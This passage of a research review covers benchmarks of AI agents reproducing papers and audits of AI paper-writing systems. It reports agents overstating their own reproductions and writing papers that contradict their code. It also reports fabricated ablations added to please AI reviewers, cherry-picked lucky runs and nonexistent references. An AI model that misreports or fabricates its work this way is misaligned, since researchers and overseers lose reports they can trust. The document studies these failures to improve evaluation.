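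CORE-Bench is a flattering control, though. Its makers only used papers whose code they had already managed to run, and the tasks need little or no training of new models. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues took papers as they found them and gave four agents one attempt at each of 100. The strongest agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the chosen result for:

- 14 of 34 papers (41%) with code, data and trained weights
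- 9 of 33 (27%) with code and data but no weights
- 4 of 33 (12%) with no code

The drop from 41% to 27% could be chance, but the drop from 41% to 12% is probably real. For the other three agents, having the weights made little difference. All four did worst without code. Across the four, 22% of attempts succeeded with code and 10% without it. The highest success rate without code was 15%, by the agent running Muse Spark 1.2.

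Agents solve nearly all of CORE-Bench but at most 41% of the RECLAIM papers whose materials are all available. The models surely explain part of the gap, since Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of the RECLAIM tests to save money. They also used a very simple scaffold, and on CORE-Bench the choice of scaffold alone moved GPT-5.4's score by 44 points. The tasks differ too, because in RECLAIM the agent has to find the right experiment among everything that was released, and for seven papers the released files give a setting that contradicts the paper. A common mistake was to measure the wrong thing, such as a different trained model from the one that produced the published number.

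### Missing details

RECLAIM scores drop when agents have no code, which is the best evidence that missing details matter. But the drop could also have other causes. An agent without code has to write the whole program as well as work out what the paper leaves out. The papers with code are also different from the papers without it, and researchers who don't release code may do work that is harder to reproduce for other reasons.

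Agents have to fill most of the gaps in a paper while they are modelling, but a bad guess can go unnoticed at that stage and lower their scores only later. This explanation is therefore compatible with the stage scores on PaperBenchX, where modelling is GPT-6 Astra's best stage. On a task about an edge coupler, a device that passes light from a fibre into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Wu and colleagues trace failures of this sort to wrong parameters, wrong modes of light or mistakes in extracting the result, and only some of these would come from a gap in the paper.

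Agents do better with fuller information, but the test by Liu and colleagues was too flawed to show how much of the gap in scores is due to missing details.

### Length and computing time

Although reproducing a paper takes longer than fixing a fault, agents in RECLAIM didn't fail because they ran out of time or computing power. The average failed attempt used 29% of its allowance. On the 12 most expensive papers, the four agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of the computing time available and succeeded once. More time didn't help o1 much on PaperBench, where it scored 24.4% with 12 hours per paper and 26.0% with 36. On PaperBenchX, Fable 5.1 did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra in a third as many steps.

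A tight enough limit can still cause agents to fail. Salunkhe and colleagues mention NatureBench, which puts a four-hour limit on tasks from *Nature* and its sister journals. Its makers attribute about a quarter of the failures to a shortage of time or budget.

Long tasks may also be hard for reasons other than time limits, since every extra step is a chance to make a mistake. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The experts behind PaperBenchX spent about ten hours on each task, including writing the rubric and checking everything. GPT-6 Astra completed 14% of those tasks, far fewer than it should have if only length mattered.

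This argument is rough, because the experts chose papers in their own fields, METR's tasks are largely software, and GPT-6 Astra may not be the model with the 27-hour horizon. But it suggests that something about the work other than its length is holding the agents back.

In RECLAIM the agents mostly stopped on their own, as they also do in software tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild a whole program by observing how the original behaves. There, 97.4% of attempts ended before the agent had used half of its text allowance, and those agents tended to submit once the visible tests passed. An agent with only a paper has no such tests to go by and has to decide for itself whether its work is good enough.

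### Specialised software

The average score on PaperBenchX ranges from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. Unfamiliar software probably accounts for some of the difference, since an agent that has seen thousands of Python projects may have seen very few that run an antenna simulator. It is hard to say how much, because the fields also differ in what their papers claim and how closely the results have to match.

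This explanation can't account for the low scores in machine learning. Agents know that field's libraries best, but scores on the full PaperBench are still around 30%. In RECLAIM, trouble with installing or building software was the main problem in only 24 of 400 attempts, and 11 of those were by a single model.

### Checking the results

Much more often, the agent wrote the method itself but never compared any part of it with the numbers in the paper. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, including 38 of the 132 attempts (29%) at papers without code.

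In successful attempts that required rebuilding a method, agents checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before devoting computing time to it. A quick, small-scale trial run, which mainly shows that the code works, distinguished successful attempts from failed ones much less clearly. Agents made one in 62% of the successful attempts and 49% of the failed ones.

We can't conclude that checking caused the successes. An agent that understands a paper well is more likely both to check its work and to get it right, and some papers report more intermediate figures to check against. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into types.

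Agents also misjudge their own results in other ways. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each task. Their confidence averaged 32%, although 93% of the attempts had succeeded, and they were no better than chance at telling which ones had failed. This hardly affected their scores on that benchmark, because running the authors' code usually gives the right answer whether or not the agent recognises it.

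METR's results are consistent with this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in coding and mathematics, and judgement is harder to check this way. The evidence is indirect, since neither task involves reproducing a paper.

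Weak checking may also be a temporary problem. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the two strongest agents skipped the comparison with the paper less often than the two weakest, but measured the wrong released item just as often.

### Memorised software tasks

The gap could also exist because software scores are too high. Models had memorized some of the SWE-bench fixes, and the high scores on SWE-Bench Pro include passes on faulty tasks. But GPT-6 Astra does well on the newly written tasks in DeepSWE, and METR's recent results include new tasks too. Memorization may add several points to scores on an old benchmark, but it can't account for most of agents' performance on software tasks.

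It should help with reproduction as well. Almost all the PaperBench papers have code online, which could be in the training data of models trained since 2024. The agents in RECLAIM are all newer than the papers they worked on. Remembering the released code would have raised their scores on the papers that came with code, and the real effect of withholding it would then be smaller than it appears from the figures.

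### Separating the explanations

The lack of code and weak checking are the best-supported explanations. Specialised software probably matters on PaperBenchX but not in machine learning, and running out of computing time and memorised software tasks explain little. Chance accounts for an unknown part of the difference. In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent carried out a faithful experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have anyone repeat the experiments by hand, so they can't tell an agent's mistake from ordinary variation between runs. If all 76 were good reproductions, the overall success rate would rise from 18% to 37%.

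Existing results can't separate missing details from weak checking, because an agent that lacks a detail also has more to check. An experiment could do it by giving the same agent the same papers under four conditions:

| | Agent works as it likes | Agent must check each part against the paper's figures |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper only** | A | B |
| **Paper and a list of the missing settings** | C | D |

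Someone would write the list from the authors' code, in plain text, so that the agent still had to write the whole program. The compulsory checks would use only numbers already in the paper, so they would add no information. If missing details are the main obstacle, C should be much better than A. If weak checking is, B should be. If only D does well, agents need both.­

A fifth group of agents could get a full specification of the same program, with hidden tests, which would turn the paper into an ordinary software task. If they also failed, the reason would be that the method is too hard for them to program, not that the paper has gaps or that they lack a way to check their work.

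The papers would have to be newer than the models, to rule out memory, and use common machine-learning libraries, to rule out specialised software. They should also vary in length, to show whether the gap grows on longer jobs. A few experts should attempt some of them under conditions A and C, because an agent's failure on a paper that people also can't reproduce is little evidence about the agent's ability. AutoExperiment, another benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, already varies the information within a paper by removing up to five functions from working code, but it covers only four papers.

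The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. The 396 RECLAIM attempts that started cost $4,835 in total, or about $12 each, so 100 papers under four conditions would cost about $5,000 with similar models. The best current models would cost more, and so would the experts' time.

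## How should systems that write whole papers be evaluated?

In the reproduction tests, a person had written the paper and an agent's code had to match it. A paper-writing system chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript, so it produces both the description and the code. The code can run and the manuscript can get good reviews even when the manuscript describes a different experiment from the one the code runs.

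### From an idea to a manuscript

The system in *Agent Laboratory* (2025) takes a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a report. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the system, describes the agents' roles. A "PhD student" agent searches for relevant papers, then plans the experiments with a "postdoc". Two "engineers" prepare the data, and a tool called mle-solver develops the experiment code. The PhD student and a "professor" then write the report with a second tool, paper-solver. In both tools, a language model scores the drafts to guide revisions, but high scores for the code and the report don't guarantee that the report describes the code accurately.

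The AI Scientist chooses the idea as well. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented it as the first system to automate machine-learning research from start to finish. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a later version with four phases:

1. **Ideas.** The system builds up a list of hypotheses, each with an experimental plan, and discards any that are too similar to published work.
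2. **Experiments.** It writes a first version of the code, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes parts of the method to see what each contributes (an ablation study). At each stage it tries many variants and carries the best one forward. It takes notes after every experiment.
3. **Manuscript.** It fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots.
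4. **Review.** A language model writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision.

Because the manuscript comes from notes and plots, a mistake in a note can reach the paper even if the code is right.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored 6.33 on average, high enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as planned. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by whether the code correctly implemented the idea. The result therefore applies to papers that had already passed a human check of text against code. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

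### Audits of text against code

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers written by five systems, including their own system of the same name. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud data centres. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model judged several times whether each paper's method section matched the submitted code, and the majority verdict counted. Meng and colleagues also reran the code to check whether it produced the score reported in the paper, except on one problem, where the score depends on the speed of the machine.

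| System | Method and code agree | Score reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 | 11 of 12 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 |

DeepScientist's scores almost always reproduced, but two-thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code. An evaluator who only reran the code would have rated DeepScientist nearly as highly as ScientistOne.

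AutoResearchClaw's design may explain its low score. Of its 23 stages, stages 10 to 13 write the code and stages 16 to 23 write the paper. The agent that writes the paper doesn't see how the program works, so it makes up names and descriptions for the algorithms. ScientistOne attaches a source, such as a line in a log, to each factual claim while it plans the paper, and later checks the draft against those sources. Even so, one of its papers described a solver guided by a language model, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

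Meng and colleagues graded their own system, and they built it to pass this kind of check. The AI Scientist's score is partly an artefact of which files it submitted. Those files included tuning loops and record-keeping code as well as the solver, and the judge model counted the extra code as a mismatch. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing that system with the others on this test. The difference between 14 and 12 papers could be chance, but the difference between 14 and 3 is too large to be. The test was also lenient. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch, so a wrong discount factor would probably have passed.

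In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents instead of specialised systems. Three agents each wrote 39 papers on 13 topics in computer science, with only short guidelines for each stage. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with the agent's files.

| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Plan and execution diverged | Paper and files disagreed |
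|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 17.9% | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 20.5% | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 33.3% | 77% |

Plan and execution diverged if, for example, the agent planned a comparison with an older method and never ran it. This isn't always dishonest, because the agent can admit in the paper that it dropped the experiment. The last column covers a more serious problem, papers whose numbers didn't match the agent's own output or whose text described components or settings that the code didn't have. Codex dropped planned work about as often as Claude Code (8 papers compared with 7), but its papers contradicted its files far less often.

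Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed classification in *Beyond the Text*. They started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning models and writes a report on each attempt. They excluded 92 because the report, code, data or trained weights were missing. They found at least one mismatch between text and code in 28 of the remaining 96.

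| Kind of mismatch | Count |
|---|---|
| The method works differently from its description | 10 |
| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code lacks the stated settings or fixes them at other values | 4 |
| A described component is missing | 4 |
| A component exists but the program never uses it | 1 |
| A reported result is typed into the code | 1 |
| The data are synthetic, or a small part of the dataset named | 0 |
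| Other problems, such as undocumented settings | 6 |

Outright fabrication was rare. Typical cases were closer to the semantic errors agents make when they reproduce someone else's paper. For example, a report attributed an improvement to one technique for estimating treatment effects, but the program used another. The counts add up to more than 28 because a repository can have several problems.

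Running the code would have missed some of these mismatches between text and code. Shen and colleagues could reproduce the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but 8 of those had such a mismatch.

Results for newer models vary widely. In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each received 15 scientific papers, with code and data, and wrote a follow-up to each in a direction proposed by a scientist. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, but six of the nine agents passed on none.

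*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined those verdicts one requirement at a time. Overall, papers failed the requirements that they match the code 52% of the time. The failure rate was 0% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% for the other six. Many of the failures were small, such as a claim of 400 training rounds when the logs recorded 320.

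GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. To test for bias, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's models cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the pass rate from a single judge model is only a rough guide to how many papers are sound.

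### What reviewers miss in the manuscript

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that extends an existing paper, starting from its text and code. They conclude that AI reviewers that read only the manuscript cannot detect discrepancies between the text and the actual results. Such a reviewer can notice that a paper contradicts itself, but it has no results against which to check a made-up experiment that fits the rest of the paper.

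Reviews can make fabrication worse. When an AI reviewer complained of too few ablation studies, the agent writing the paper often invented some, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data and gave it the real results in a clearly organised form. Organising the results helped more than the instruction, but the final papers still described minor experiments that nobody had run.

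These observations come from developing one system, not from a controlled test, but other evidence suggests that the problem is general. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit called FabScore, in which 21.2% of the claims in AI-written papers were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabricated ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared reviews with and without access to the agent's files. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). When the three coding agents reviewed the papers with access to the files, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42, which nearly closed the gap between them. The change of reviewers may explain part of the drop, and the agents reviewed no human-written papers this way. Still, Claude Code's papers had more mismatches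 for these reviewers to find, and their scores fell further.

Giving reviewers the code also helps when people wrote the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals, gives examples of AI reviewers reading the submitted code and finding bugs, leaked test data and departures from the described method.

### Four separate checks

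These faults differ too much for one test to find them all. A better evaluation would have four checks:

1. The code runs.
2. The code does what the text says.
3. A clean replay gives the reported numbers.
4. An independent agent can reproduce the work from the text alone.

The table shows which checks would catch some common faults.

| Fault | Code runs | Code matches text | Replay gives the numbers | Text is enough to reproduce |
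|---|---|---|---|---|
| A required file is missing | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| The code uses a different algorithm | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| A reported number comes from another experiment | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Test data leak into training | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| The text omits a setting that matters | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| The result is the luckiest of many runs | No | No | No | Sometimes |

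**Running the code** takes less effort than any other check. A person or an agent has to install the software on a suitable machine, but a short run is enough, and it would have caught the five AutoResearchClaw programs that relied on files missing from the submission. The auditor can also cause a run to fail. Shen and colleagues' auditing system, ReAgent, ran the experiments in 76% of the 96 repositories, while Codex, using the same model (GPT-5.4), ran them in 60%.

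When a program can't run, an auditor should record the result it was meant to check as blocked, not false. In one repository, the file that should have held a model's trained weights was a web page. ReAgent could run only the last step and got 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. This didn't show that the reported number was wrong, because the auditor couldn't repeat the procedure that produced it.

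**Comparing the code with the text** requires a judge model to read both, and often a person to settle doubtful cases. The judge should look for steps missing from either one, as the best tools for human-written papers do, because a step that appears only in the code can matter as much as one that appears only in the text. The judge also has to trace what the program does when it runs. In one paper by Miyai and colleagues' system, the code contained the process that the text described, but as an option that was never switched on in the experiment.

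False alarms are the main problem. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 repositories with mismatches, but its reported scores imply that it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Codex found 19 and wrongly flagged 47. Anyone who acted on the flags without checking them would have wrongly faulted many sound reports. ReAgent's verdicts were right 78% of the time, only a little better than the 71% an auditor would get by never flagging anything.

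This check also favors vague papers. If a paper describes its method in one general sentence, almost any program will fit that description, so a judge will find no contradiction.

Rerunning a paper's final experiments from scratch takes as much computing time as the original runs did. The auditor also needs to know which command should produce which number. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a conference where authors filled in a table linking their results to commands, with the expected output and an acceptable margin of error. An agent then examined the code and ran it where it could. A paper-writing system could fill in the same kind of table before the audit, so that nobody could widen the margin after seeing the result.

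The margin should depend on how much the result normally varies. Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and allowed a margin of 1% or three standard deviations as a percentage of the average score, whichever was larger. If a program's scores averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin would be 3 × 0.5 ÷ 50, or 3%.

With this method they found that The AI Scientist had reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher score came from a variant that the system had tried in an ablation study. Most unsupported numbers seem to arise from mix-ups like this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the agents' files didn't support. In 47 of these cases, the number appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment or measure. For example, one reported error rate was the standard deviation from another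 run. Searching the files for the reported number is therefore a poor substitute for a replay, since it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

A replay can't reveal that an agent ran the same experiment many times and kept the best result. If the script fixes the random seed, every replay reproduces the lucky result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a study in which agents selected results this way and barely disclosed it. Only a record of every run would reveal the practice, and most of the systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* don't provide one. Of those systems, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released seeds or execution traces. The survey didn't test whether the code ran. For most systems, then, an outsider can at least attempt the first two checks but can't see how the system arrived at its published number.

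**Reproducing the work from the text alone** is the only check that doesn't rely on the system's own code, so it can reveal a vague description or a result that depended on a lucky random seed. It is also the hardest to interpret because, as *Read the Paper, Write the Code* points out, the outcome depends on both the agent's ability and the paper's completeness. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the best agent reproduced only 15% of human-written papers without code.

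At that rate, a failure is almost no evidence against a paper. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper is sound and complete, and that the agent reproduces 15% of such papers and none of the others. After one failed attempt, the probability falls only to:

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 1) = 46%

If the agent could reproduce 80% of sound papers, a failure would lower the probability that a paper is sound to 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or 17%. This check will therefore become much more useful as agents improve, but for now a success is more informative than a failure.

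An auditor can make failures easier to interpret by giving a second copy of the agent both the text and the code. If only the copy with the code succeeds, the text probably lacks something. If both fail, the problem may lie with the agent or the experiment. The auditor should also remove the results from the text, so that the agent can't adjust its choices until the numbers match. Ideally, the agent should use a different model from the one that wrote the paper, because a similar model might fill a gap in the same way and leave it undetected. The pass mark should be based on human-written papers in the same field, since many of those also leave choices open, as most of the *Nature* papers that Wang and colleagues examined did.

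Reproducing a paper from its text can easily cost more than the paper did. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 on each paper, while one reproduction attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 with cheap models, and a fair test needs several attempts. The other checks can take much less time than the original work. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours on average to produce a paper, and grading took about 28 minutes. A sensible evaluator would run the first two checks on every paper, replay the main results, and try to reproduce a random sample from the text.

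Evaluations should report whether a paper's numbers reproduce separately from whether its descriptions are accurate, because an average would hide differences between systems. DeepScientist's numbers reproduced but its descriptions were often wrong, while AI-Researcher's descriptions were more accurate but its numbers reproduced less often. Separate results also show how many papers pass each check. Of AutoSOTA's 188 repositories, 96 had enough material to audit, 33 of those gave the reported numbers, and 25 of the 33 also had code that matched the text. In total, 13% of the original set passed everything Shen and colleagues tested, though many of the rest could not be fully checked and were not shown to be wrong.

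The four checks don't cover the reference list, though looking up the references takes little effort. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, 21% of DeepScientist's references didn't exist.

### Whether the research was worth doing

A paper could pass all four checks and still be worthless because nobody needed to know its result. Suppose a system trains a standard model with two random seeds, finds that the accuracy differs by 0.1 points, and reports this correctly. The paper passes because the code runs and matches the text, a replay gives the same numbers, and any competent agent could repeat the work.

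The checks compare the parts of a project with one another. They don't show whether the question matters, which depends on what the field already knows and would like to know, or whether the conclusions follow from the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed agents' attempts at work similar to two papers they had written. They scored the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised both for poor motivation and for contributing nothing new. One agent, whose experiments might well have reproduced perfectly, had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could.

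Larger studies also suggest that a paper can have integrity but lack merit. *FARS* (2026) reports human reviews of 140 papers by an automated research system. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 papers. Only 16 of the 140 reached the acceptance threshold, so at least 85 of the 101 papers with no flagged problem fell short. ScientistOne did almost perfectly in its makers' audit, yet an automated reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers. A frequent complaint was that papers lacked comparisons with published methods.

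*Into the Unknown* comes closest to testing merit directly. Before the agents started, scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers that they thought could be published if done well, and set the conditions for success. No paper met all the conditions, including the 11 by GPT-6 Astra that passed the integrity check. The judge graded each paper four times. Of the 90 gradings that got past the integrity check, 86 stopped because the submission was incomplete and only 4 failed on the scientists' standard, so the result is weaker evidence of poor science than it seems. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can choose a question worth asking, because the scientists chose the questions.
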